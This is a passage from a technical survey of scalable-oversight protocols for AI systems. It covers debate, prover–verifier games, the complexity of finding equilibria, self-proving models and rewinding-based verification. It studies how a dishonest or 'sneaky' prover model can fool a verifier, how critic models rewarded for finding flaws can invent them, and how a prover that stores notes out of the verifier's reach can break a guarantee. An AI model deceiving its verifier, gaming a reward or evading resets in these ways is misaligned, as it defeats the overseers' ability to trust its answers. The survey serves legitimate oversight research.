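| Type of guarantee | The honest side beats any opponent | Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader | Dominant strategies |

In prover–estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob for one particular Alice. When training changes Alice, Bob's probabilities may no longer be good enough. Even at equilibrium, an Alice who is right on 95% of questions may be wrong on the ones that matter most. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, nevertheless give a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

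A dominant strategy is also a better target for training, because it doesn't change when the opponent does. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, an honest Alice wins with certainty if she meets the conditions, so she loses nothing by committing to one network, although such a commitment can put a player at a disadvantage under arbitrary rules. Bob's strategy of choosing a subclaim at random is only approximately dominant. In a single debate, he would do better if he happened to know which subclaim was false. After enough repetitions, random choice catches a false answer almost every time, so no other strategy can do noticeably better.

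Both protocols based on stability reject some true claims. If every argument Alice can find for a claim is unstable, she loses even when both debaters know she is right. The protocols can't accept such arguments, because nothing distinguishes them from obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough to verify. The theorems don't show how often stable arguments exist for such decisions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open question.

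### Why ρ^d questions are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Their bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the entire tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit. It assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different and that each step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human answers to decide correctly with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For 90% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about 840,000 answers. The count includes answers that Bob predicts, so the bound applies to the total work of oversight, not just to the number of questions that people have to answer.

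A few errors at the bottom can overturn the claim at the top. Suppose each true claim has 12 subclaims, 8 of which are true, and more than half must be true for the claim to hold. Errors on two of those 8 are enough to overturn it. Over ten levels, 2^10 = 1,024 errors at the bottom overturn the top claim, and they can be hidden among 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, answers. Each question the checker asks about these answers finds an error with probability of about one in a million.

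The bound doesn't apply if many branches of the tree lead to the same question, because one answer then settles all of them. The bound also assumes that Alice can use any strategy, however much computation it takes. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might do better by exploiting the limits on what she can compute.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to do this. In the factoring example, Bob could choose two large primes, multiply them and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether an interval contains a factor of the product. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he can prove that it is wrong because he knows the factors. This would show that she can't answer such questions reliably.

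The method requires test questions whose answers Bob knows and which Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. For some problems, nobody knows how to produce such questions. One example is finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, outputs a fixed string. If the string may vary between questions, Bob can choose an input first and use its hash as the target. It remains unclear which problems allow such test questions.

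## Equilibria of succinct games that are not zero-sum

Debate is zero-sum by design, but prover–verifier games are not. The minimax theorem and the algorithms that depend on it don't apply outside zero-sum games.

Suppose two players each choose between A and B. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, since neither player gains by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. So knowing that the players are in equilibrium doesn't tell us what they earn. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. That isn't true here, because if one player chooses A and the other chooses B, both earn nothing and either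 would gain by switching.

Linear programming fails for a related reason. In an equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to best replies. So every row of the table either has probability zero or has an expected payoff equal to the highest available, and linear inequalities cannot express this either-or condition. If we knew which strategies had positive probability, a linear program could find the probabilities. But if each player has 20 strategies, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to try.

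### Following a line to its end

In a 2005 draft, Schoenebeck and Vadhan called it a "glaring open question" whether a polynomial-time algorithm could find an equilibrium from a two-player payoff table. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist, because the problem was soon shown to be complete for a class called PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved this for games with at least four players. Others extended the result to three players, and Chen and Deng proved it for two in 2006.

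The standard PPAD-complete problem is End-of-the-Line. Two small circuits describe a huge set of arrows between n-bit strings. One circuit gives the successor of each string and the other its predecessor, so at most one arrow enters each string and at most one leaves it. The string 000…0 has a successor but no predecessor, and the task is to find another string where a line begins or ends. With three bits, the arrows might be:

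- 000 → 101 → 110 → 011
- 001 → 100
- 010 → 111 → 010

The valid answers are 011, 001 and 100. There is always at least one, because the line from 000…0 can't go on forever and can't rejoin itself without giving some string two predecessors. But with 100 bits, the line may have up to 2^100 strings, and nobody knows a general way to find an end much faster than by following it. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one. No one has proved that any problem in PPAD can't be solved in polynomial time, and if P equals NP, they all can be.

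Finding an equilibrium of a game given as an explicit payoff table is unlikely to be NP-hard, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. If the problem were NP-hard, an efficient algorithm could use an equilibrium finder to show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and the equilibria it received would serve as a short, checkable proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, which most theorists consider unlikely.

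Approximate equilibria are easier to find than exact ones when the game is given as an explicit table. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2003 that the theorem on short lists extends to games that are not zero-sum. For two players with N strategies each, there is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which both choose uniformly from lists of about 4 ln(4N)/ε² strategies. For any exact equilibrium, some such pair of lists keeps each player's payoff within ε/2 of its equilibrium level. In the token game, each list has about 4.3 million messages at ε = 0.1, eight times as many as in the zero-sum case. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium by trying all lists takes time of order N^(ln N), ignoring constants in the exponent, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Rubinstein gave evidence in 2016 that this running time is close to the best possible. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that the problem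 is still PPAD-complete when ε shrinks polynomially as the table grows.

### Four questions about a circuit game

Schoenebeck and Vadhan study games in which a circuit computes the payoffs, instead of a table listing them. The results below are for two players. "Approximate" means that ε is fixed or shrinks polynomially, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Question | Explicit table, exact | Circuit game, exact | Circuit game, approximate |
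|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given profile an equilibrium? | In P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there an equilibrium in pure strategies? | In P | Σ2p-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Is there an equilibrium that pays each player at least a given amount? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Find an equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Between EXP and NEXP | Between promise-S2p and Σ2p |

Checking whether a profile (a choice of strategy for every player) is an equilibrium is in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short, checkable proof. Here the proof is one strategy that would give some player a higher payoff. Proving that a profile is an equilibrium means ruling out every alternative, which is hard even with one player. Suppose the player can either take a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit and receive its output. Taking 0 is an equilibrium exactly when the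 circuit never outputs 1. Two trained models that have stopped improving against each other may therefore still be far from equilibrium, because there can be a much better reply that training has not found.

### Equilibria without randomness

The proof for pure strategies turns any question of the form "is there an x such that C(x, y) = 1 for every y?" into a game. Alice chooses an x or passes, and Bob chooses a y or passes. Bob's payoff is 1 minus Alice's, and Alice's payoffs are as follows.

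| | Bob chooses y | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses x | C(x, y) | 1 |
| Alice passes | 1 | 0 |

If some x works for every y, Alice can choose it and earn 1. Bob then gets 0 whatever he does, so neither player gains by switching, and this is a pure equilibrium.

Suppose instead that every x fails for some y. In any pure profile, one player earns 0, and that player can always switch and earn 1:

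- If Alice earns 0 and Bob has chosen a y, she can pass. If Bob has passed, she can choose any x.
- If Bob earns 0 and Alice has chosen an x, he can choose a y for which it fails. If Alice has passed, he can pass too.

So there is no pure equilibrium, and since the gain from switching is always 1, there is no approximate one for any ε below 1. This proves that the problem is Σ2p-hard. It is also in Σ2p, because a pure equilibrium exists exactly when there is a profile from which no player can gain by switching strategy alone.

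Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the equilibria, so this game is effectively zero-sum. The difficulty comes from forbidding mixed strategies, as it did for a debater who must commit to one deterministic network.

### Does a good equilibrium exist?

When equilibria differ in payoff, we may want to know whether one with a high payoff exists. In a zero-sum game every equilibrium has the same payoff, so this is a question about the game's value, and its approximate version is promise-S2p-complete. In games that are not zero-sum, the problem is Σ2p-complete, which is strictly harder unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

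Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove this with a game that we can describe in terms of claims and objections. Alice and Bob each either pass or submit a claim x together with an objection y. The objection succeeds if C(x, y) = 0. If both pass, they earn 0.1 each. If only one passes, that player earns 0.9 and the other nothing. If they submit different claims, both earn nothing. If they submit the same claim, their payoffs (Alice's first) depend on the objections:

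| | Bob's objection fails | Bob's objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's objection fails | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| Alice's objection succeeds | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If some claim survives every objection, the game has an equilibrium that pays each player at least 0.9, in which both players submit that claim. Neither player gains by deviating, because changing the objection makes no difference, changing the claim reduces the payoff to 0, and passing pays the same 0.9.

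If every claim has a successful objection, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Both can do well if their objections fail, but each does better with an objection that succeeds. No equilibrium can then give both of them 0.9, even approximately. Suppose that in some 0.01-equilibrium each received at least 0.89, or 1.78 in total. The only outcome with a total above 1 is the one where both submit the same claim with objections that fail, and its total is 1.8, so it would have to occur at least 97.5% of the time. Alice could replace each failing objection with one that succeeds against the same claim. This would never lower her payoff, and would raise it by 0.1 at least 97.5% of the time. She would gain more than 0.09 on average, so the profile is not a 0.01-equilibrium.

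One equilibrium of this game is easy to find. Both players can pass, because a player who submits a claim while the other passes earns 0 instead of 0.1. The hard part is determining whether a better equilibrium exists. Even if one does, neither player has an incentive to move towards it while the other is passing.

Whether honest play can be an equilibrium is a question about a property that some equilibria have and others lack. For games given as explicit tables, Gilboa and Zemel, and later Conitzer and Sandholm, found that deciding whether an equilibrium with a given property exists is NP-complete for almost any such property. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which a player never uses a particular strategy, such as lying. These results concern arbitrary games, so a designer may still be able to prove that a particular game has an honest equilibrium,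 as some work on prover–verifier games does. The designer still has to make sure that the players don't settle on a different equilibrium.

The exact version is harder because a mixed strategy can encode an exponentially long proof. Schoenebeck and Vadhan start from a formula with N variables, where N is exponentially large and a small circuit produces the clauses. Each player names a variable, a clause, or a literal (a variable or its negation). If both players name literals and these don't contradict each other, each player gets N − 1. A player who names a variable or clause when the other names a literal gets N, unless the literal belongs to that variable or clause, in which case the player gets 0.

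If Alice gives some variable a total probability below 1/N, Bob can name it and earn more than N − 1. She must therefore give each variable a total probability of 1/N, which limits Bob to N(1 − 1/N) = N − 1. She must also use literals that satisfy every clause, or Bob can name an unsatisfied one. An equilibrium that pays both players N − 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and the players' probabilities encode that assignment. The proof works only for errors up to 1/(2N³), which is exponentially small.

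### Finding any equilibrium

Finding equilibria for all two-player circuit games is at least as hard as finding them for zero-sum ones, which are a special case. An exact equilibrium may be too long to write down, so the proof is only about the probability of one particular move. Schoenebeck and Vadhan take a zero-sum game of value v and give each player one extra move. They set the payoffs so that in every equilibrium the second player uses the extra move with probability (1 + v)/(2 + v). This probability is at least 1/2 exactly when v is at least 0, which is EXP-hard to decide.

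Finding approximate equilibria is promise-S2p-hard, by a similar argument from the result on approximating the value. The upper bound comes from guessing two short lists of strategies and checking that no strategy does much better against either. The exact difficulty lies somewhere between these bounds. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could do both the guessing and the checking, and so find approximate equilibria of two-player circuit games even when they are not zero-sum.

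### Many players with few strategies

With many players, even the payoffs become hard to compute. If 100 players each toss a coin to choose between two actions, each player's expected payoff is an average over 2^100 outcomes. Computing it exactly is a problem in #P, the class of problems that count solutions. Random sampling gives a good estimate quickly, so the approximate problem is in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

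The next table gives Schoenebeck and Vadhan's results for circuit games with many players and two strategies per player. In the table, "nearly exact" means within an exponentially small error, because a three-player game can have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, as Nash and Shapley showed in 1950.

| Question | Nearly exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given profile an equilibrium? | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete |
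| Is there an equilibrium in pure strategies? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there an equilibrium that pays each player at least a given amount? | NP^#P-complete | MA-complete |
| Find an equilibrium | Between P^#P and NP^#P | Between BPP and MA |

These classes differ from the two-player ones because each player has only one alternative to the current choice, which makes it easy to check whether a pure profile is an equilibrium. If there are many players and each has exponentially many strategies, the classes for the last three questions are the same as for two players.

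The lower bound in the bottom right corner is weak, since theorists regard BPP as tractable. Rubinstein's *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* gives stronger evidence of hardness when players have more actions. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with 10,000 actions per player and ε = 10^−8. Both numbers stay fixed as the number of players grows.

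The proof turns End-of-the-Line into a game in which players imitate each other. It draws the lines as paths through a high-dimensional cube and constructs a continuous function f that moves every point of the cube noticeably, except near the ends of paths. A point that f barely moves therefore reveals an end. The game has two groups of players, each with one player per coordinate, and every player picks a number between 0 and 1 from a fine grid. A player in the first group loses the squared distance between their number and that of their partner in the second group. A player in the second group loses the squared distance between their number and the matching coordinate of f(a), where a is the point the first group chose. In equilibrium, the first group copies the second and the second copies f(a), so a is close to f(a).

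For strings of 100 bits, this game has 404 players, and its payoff table would have 10^1,616 entries. Each of these games has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the hardness doesn't depend on complicated probabilities. Goldberg and Roth showed that, for games with a concise description, polynomially many payoff lookups are enough to determine an approximate equilibrium, so the hardness lies in computing the equilibrium from those lookups.

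Rubinstein's theorem uses a strict definition of approximation, in which every action a player uses must be within ε of the best. An ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium only requires each player's average payoff to be within ε of the best, so it can be easier to find. The theorem also needs many players. For two players with exponentially many strategies, the promise-S2p-hardness result above is stronger, because an algorithm for finding those equilibria could solve every problem in NP, and hence in PPAD.

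### Avoiding the worst reply

*Avoiding the Worst*, published in October 2026, studies the weakest possible version of the requirement, in which players only have to avoid their worst reply. A reply counts as the worst only if every alternative is strictly better, so a tie for last place is acceptable. The paper considers pure strategies in circuit games where each player has the same fixed number m ≥ 2 of actions and the number of players grows. Deciding whether such a game has a profile in which nobody plays their worst reply is NP-complete. With two actions, avoiding the worst reply means choosing the best, so the result is new only for m ≥ 3.

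The proof assigns m players to each input of a circuit. If the players in each group agree on a value for their input, and these values make the circuit output 1, every player receives a large bonus that they would lose by deviating. Otherwise, player ℓ in a group receives the remainder when ℓ plus the sum of the group's actions is divided by m.

With m = 3, suppose the three players in a group choose 0, 2 and 2. The sum is 4, and the players receive 5, 6 and 7 modulo 3, which are 2, 0 and 1. The second player gets 0 and would get more with either of the other actions, so this is the player's worst reply. Every group has exactly one player with a remainder of 0, so somebody plays a worst reply unless the players have found a satisfying input.

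Finding an equilibrium can still be hard when all players have the same payoff function. A pure equilibrium always exists in such a game, because the profile with the highest payoff is one, but finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, where PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum. Players can reach one by switching to better choices one player at a time, but this can take exponentially many steps.

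The problem becomes easy if a few players are allowed to play their worst reply. When each player has m actions, a profile drawn at random gives each player a worst reply with probability at most 1/m, so with ten actions, at least 90% of players avoid their worst reply on average. A randomised algorithm can find a profile that meets this 90% target by drawing a few at random, but guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard. If players must choose best replies instead, the threshold drops to 10%.

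Finding a profile in which no player plays a worst reply also becomes easy if each player interacts with only a few others. If each player has 28 actions and at most three neighbours who affect their payoff, such a profile always exists, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Deciding whether one of these games has a pure equilibrium is still NP-complete.

This hardness result does not extend to two players with many actions. If two players choose at random among m actions, the probability that either one plays a worst reply is at most 2/m. In the token game, that probability is less than one in 10^4,698, so in almost any pair of messages, even gibberish, neither message is a worst reply to the other.

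## Which hardness results carry over to prover–verifier games

A prover–verifier game has two players whose rewards agree on true claims and conflict on false ones, so neither the zero-sum theorems nor the results for general games automatically apply. Which results apply depends mainly on when the verifier chooses its strategy. If a developer writes the verifier by hand and never changes it, only the prover chooses a strategy. If the verifier learns but commits first, the game is a Stackelberg game. If both learn at once, the relevant theory is Nash equilibria in general games.

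### A verifier that never changes

Suppose the verifier is a fixed polynomial-time program and the prover sends it a single message. Finding a message that the program accepts is a typical NP search problem. If the program accepts satisfying assignments of a formula, for example, the prover has to find one. The prover is the only player, so there is no equilibrium to compute.

If the verifier can ask random questions over many rounds, the prover needs a plan that covers all of them. Approximating the best plan's chance of acceptance is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because the polynomial-memory algorithm for open debates also computes this chance if it takes the average instead of the best move at each of the verifier's turns. The hardness follows from Shamir's 1992 theorem that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems for which a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check every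 "yes" answer by questioning an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

The proof reduces a claim about exponentially many cases to a claim about one random point. Suppose the prover claims that exactly three of the four possible assignments satisfy "x OR y". The formula can be written as the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for the other one, so the prover has to show that the four values of p add up to 3. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, say one near a billion.

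1. The prover sends g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which is x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and the prover sends h(y) = p(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = g(5) = 6.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and checks without help that h(7) = p(5, 7). Both are −23.

A prover who claims that the total is 4 has to send a false g, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the random number in step 2 almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The verifier catches that claim in the last check. With 100 variables, the verifier makes about 100 such checks, although there are 2^100 assignments. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced this method for counting problems. Shamir extended it to formulas that alternate between "for some" and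 "for all", which can express every problem in PSPACE.

Debate also decides every problem in PSPACE, but unlike IP = PSPACE, the debate theorem relativizes, meaning that it still holds when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. This matters for oversight because part of the computation may be a human judgement. In step 3 of the IP = PSPACE proof, the verifier evaluates the formula at x = 5 and y = 7, which are not truth values. Nobody can do this for a human judgement, because a person can answer question 0 or question 1 but not "question 5". *How to Avoid Debate* describes this difference as the reason for adding a second prover.

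The theorem also places no limit on the honest prover's work. With 100 variables, computing g directly means adding up 2^99 terms for each value of x. If the prover is a network of limited size, the problem drops from PSPACE to MA, because a program can run a proposed network against the verifier many times and estimate how often the network succeeds. The problem is still NP-hard, since one round is enough to pose the satisfiability problem.

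### A verifier that commits first

Now suppose the verifier picks a network V and the prover then picks the best network P against it. Whether the verifier can reach an accuracy of t is the question

"Is there a verifier V whose accuracy is at least t against some prover P that V accepts at least as often as any other prover?"

This question has the form "there is a V and a P such that for every P′", so it is in Σ2p if a program can compute the acceptance rates and the accuracy. The wording assumes that if several provers tie for the highest acceptance rate, the verifier faces the one it prefers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires the guarantee to hold against the tied prover that is worst for the verifier. The form then becomes "there is a V such that for every P there is a better P′, or V's accuracy against P is at least t", which is at the third level of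 the polynomial hierarchy.

The problem is Σ2p-hard even when the payoffs are those of a prover–verifier game. We can turn any question of the form "is there a w that works for every m?" into a game with two equally likely problems, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The verifier chooses w. On the "yes" problem, it then accepts every message. On the "no" problem, it accepts a message m exactly when w fails for m, and the prover looks for such an m. If some w works for every m, the verifier can get both problems right by choosing it. Otherwise, its accuracy is 50% whichever w it chooses. Because the gap between 100% and 50% is so large, even approximating the verifier's best accuracy is hard.

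If the verifier can commit to a mixture of networks, its best accuracy is 1/2 plus half the value of the zero-sum game in which one side picks w and the other picks m. Approximating this accuracy is therefore promise-S2p-hard.

Both arguments depend on a verifier whose architecture prevents it from rejecting everything on the "no" problem. Such a verifier is unusual, since an ordinary network could memorise two answers.

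Anil and colleagues considered all eight ways to order the prover's choice of strategy, the verifier's choice of strategy and the arrival of the problem, including simultaneous choices. Besides the prover-first order, in which messages are uninformative, four others fail because the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy. It can then choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct, without learning to check proofs. Of the remaining three, only the two in which the verifier moves first guarantee a complete and sound protocol at every equilibrium.

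Hammond and Adam-Day extend the game to several rounds of conversation. The verifier's loss is its error rate on the worst "yes" problem plus its error rate on the worst "no" problem. The prover's loss is the first of these rates minus the second, so the prover does best when the verifier always answers "yes". Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the two error rates add up to less than 1, and prove that the valid systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria with the verifier as leader.

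Judging a verifier by its worst problem instead of its average changes which verifiers count as valid. A verifier that errs one time in three on every problem is valid, and repetition can make it reliable. A verifier that is always right on 99% of problems and always fooled on the rest has a much lower average error rate, but it isn't valid, and repetition doesn't help. Hammond and Adam-Day also show that Anil and colleagues' result depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. Without these restrictions, being an equilibrium of the one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

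Because of the equivalence, designing a proof system means finding an equilibrium, which may be no easier. To improve a verifier that moves first by gradient descent, a developer has to know how the prover's best reply changes as the verifier changes. The exact formula involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each of the prover's weights, which is 10^12 entries for a prover with a million weights.

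### Two learners at once

If neither player commits first, the upper bounds for general two-player circuit games apply, so finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is no harder than Σ2p. The problem is also promise-S2p-hard, because the game with w and m again contains an arbitrary zero-sum game.

The difficulty of deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is less clear. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's proof that the problem is Σ2p-complete relies on a prisoner's dilemma, and a game that rewards one side for accuracy and the other for acceptance doesn't obviously contain one. The PPAD results concern explicit payoff tables, which would be far too large for these games.

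In practice, the bigger danger is that training easily finds the wrong equilibrium, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, because neither player can introduce a protocol alone.

### What training reached

Anil and colleagues wanted to find equilibria in which the verifier leads, but trained for Nash equilibria because calculating the prover's response took too much compute. Every verifier-led equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could train and then test whether the result was verifier-led.

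In their simplest experiment, a prover sees a random bit and sends one of 16 tokens. One token is available only when the bit is 1, another only when it is 0, and the rest are always available. They prove that ordinary gradient descent by both players leads to the intended protocol, in which the verifier answers "yes" only to the token that proves the bit is 1. The proof assumes that the prover starts with some probability on every allowed token and that a small extra term in the verifier's loss keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. If the prover leads, gradient descent ends with uninformative tokens.

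In the other experiment, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier has to determine the sign's colour. It can look at only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims.

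The paper's tables label these rejection rates "precision", but the captions use "specificity", which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Specificity makes sense here, because a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of 0.

Such attacks can't establish soundness, because proving that no message fools a given verifier is coNP-hard in general.

The 2024 experiments by Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. In the first, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices were the same apart from their vertex labels. The verifier's architecture limited how well it could do alone. It learned to classify the test cases almost perfectly with a conversation of several rounds, but debate, a single message and questioning two separate provers brought no improvement. The task favours conversation because the verifier can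 pick a vertex in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which it can't do when only the prover speaks.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o-mini inserted subtle bugs into half of the programs, with a median change of seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers, and both trained for eight rounds on conversations that had gone well. The one-prover conversation and the version with two separate provers improved accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

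Part of this gain may come from a weakness in the training method, which kept only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. This made some verifiers increasingly reluctant to accept anything. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the guesses with the true answers, the verifier without a prover became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. For every protocol, though, the replacement reduced the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the methods designed for Stackelberg equilibria, so the experiments don't show whether those would have done better.

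Kirchner and colleagues came closer to the intended order of moves. In each round, they first trained the verifier, from the same starting point every time, on correct and incorrect solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. They then kept it fixed while they trained the prover by reinforcement learning. Each round was therefore a fixed-verifier problem, and the sequence of rounds was a search by best responses, which can take time of order √N in the worst case.

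Kirchner and colleagues' theorem on Stackelberg equilibria assumes that a prover earns more for any solution that fits its role, helpful or sneaky, than for any that doesn't. Training went badly with a reward scheme that meets this assumption. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The scheme that worked best violates the assumption, because it gives the same penalty to every solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fits the role.

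Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. How far this went depended on the size of the verifier, here measured by pretraining compute relative to the prover's:

| Verifier's relative compute | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Some attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps |
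| 1 | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped the smallest and largest verifiers. They offer two other explanations: the smallest may be unable to check the solutions at all, and a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

People also judged solutions within 45 seconds. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to judge. After training in the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as at the start. Its accuracy rose, but less than with training for correctness alone, and this difference is called a legibility tax.

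They suggested that a second model could rewrite solutions in a checkable form. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea, using a solver trained for correctness and a translator that makes the solver's answers easy to check. The paper proves that the equilibria of the new game correspond exactly to translators that are faithful and checkable, and reports stable training without a legibility tax.

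Learned critics are also used in large-scale training. According to Li and colleagues, in 2025 Shao and others used a debate-like method for mathematical reasoning in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. The second critic is needed because a model rewarded only for finding flaws can gain by inventing them. However, if all the models learn together, they may reach an equilibrium in which the critics are wrong in compatible ways.

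### Supplying the honest prover

A designer can avoid the search for an equilibrium by choosing a sound verifier and a fast strategy that convinces it. For example, a prover can show that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 by sending the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks the subtraction and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53. Finding an accepted message is NP-hard for arbitrary verifiers, but here Euclid's algorithm finds one quickly.

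Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum applied this approach to machine learning in 2024 with self-proving models, which learn to prove their answers to a fixed verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts these models with prover–verifier games, which have mainly served as a training method. A self-proving model's verifier is written by hand and checks each answer when the model gives it.

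As usual, soundness holds for every input and every prover, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. A badly trained model therefore fails to prove some correct answers, but it can't get false ones accepted more often than the verifier's error rate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, this assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, and a person checking by hand may make mistakes.

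Self-proving models cover only computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgement. Some computations with an oracle have no efficient proof. For example, if the output is whether the oracle answers "yes" to an even number of a million questions, one false answer changes the result, so a verifier would have to check nearly all the answers.

*How to Avoid Debate* therefore considers robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover supplies an answer to every question and proves that, given these answers, the computation produces the claimed output. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers against the oracle. With a million questions and ε = 1%, a false output requires more than 10,000 wrong answers, and a sample of 300 includes at least one with a probability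 of about 95%. This robustness condition is closely related to the stability that some debate protocols require.

The protocol is more complicated if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover might change its account of the earlier answers after hearing which later ones the verifier wants to check. To prevent this, the prover first sends a short checksum of the answers at each level, and its later proofs must agree with the checksums.

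The honest prover runs in polynomial time. The number of oracle queries the verifier makes grows with 1/ε and the number of levels, but its running time still depends on the size and depth of the computation. A version that uses cryptography removes this dependence, though it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Another version works without robustness if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier can then query the oracle at values other than 0 and 1, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and needs only one query.

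*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the computation needed by using a developer's ability to save and restore a model's state. The prover computes a long encoded record of the computation but doesn't send it. To read part of the record, the verifier restores the prover to the moment it completed the record and asks for that part. The prover can't adapt its answer to the verifier's other questions, so the record is effectively fixed. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation, and after a one-time preparation, the verifier's time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, ignoring logarithmic factors.

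This protocol needs no cryptography and no truthful opponent, but its guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations with between 256 and 67 million oracle calls. The oracle was a classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. At an error probability of 2^−40, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls across this range. It ran faster than direct computation when the computation had about seven million calls or more, and took one eighth as long at the largest size. A sample this small can achieve that error probability only if roughly 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to produce a false output, so these computations were much more robust than the 1% example. The honest prover followed a program, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would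 learn to act as an honest prover.

### Provers who work for pay

Rational proofs, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, use payments instead of acceptance to motivate the prover. Suppose the prover reports that a fraction p of assignments satisfy a formula. The verifier tests one random assignment and pays 1 − (b − p)², where b is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected payment is highest when p is the true fraction, and an error of e lowers it by e². A prover who cares only about money will therefore report the exact fraction, even though the verifier tests only one assignment.

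The incentive to count correctly can be tiny. With 100 variables, miscounting by one assignment changes p by 2^−100, and the prover loses only 2^−200 (about 6 × 10^−61). Theorists therefore specify a utility gap u and require the protocol to work even if provers ignore losses smaller than 1/u.

In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh study several provers who each maximise their own payment. In their example, Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check the answer. He sets the payments so that Megan gains by contradicting Merlin exactly when Merlin is wrong. The provers play a game with each other, but Arthur isn't a player because he follows fixed rules.

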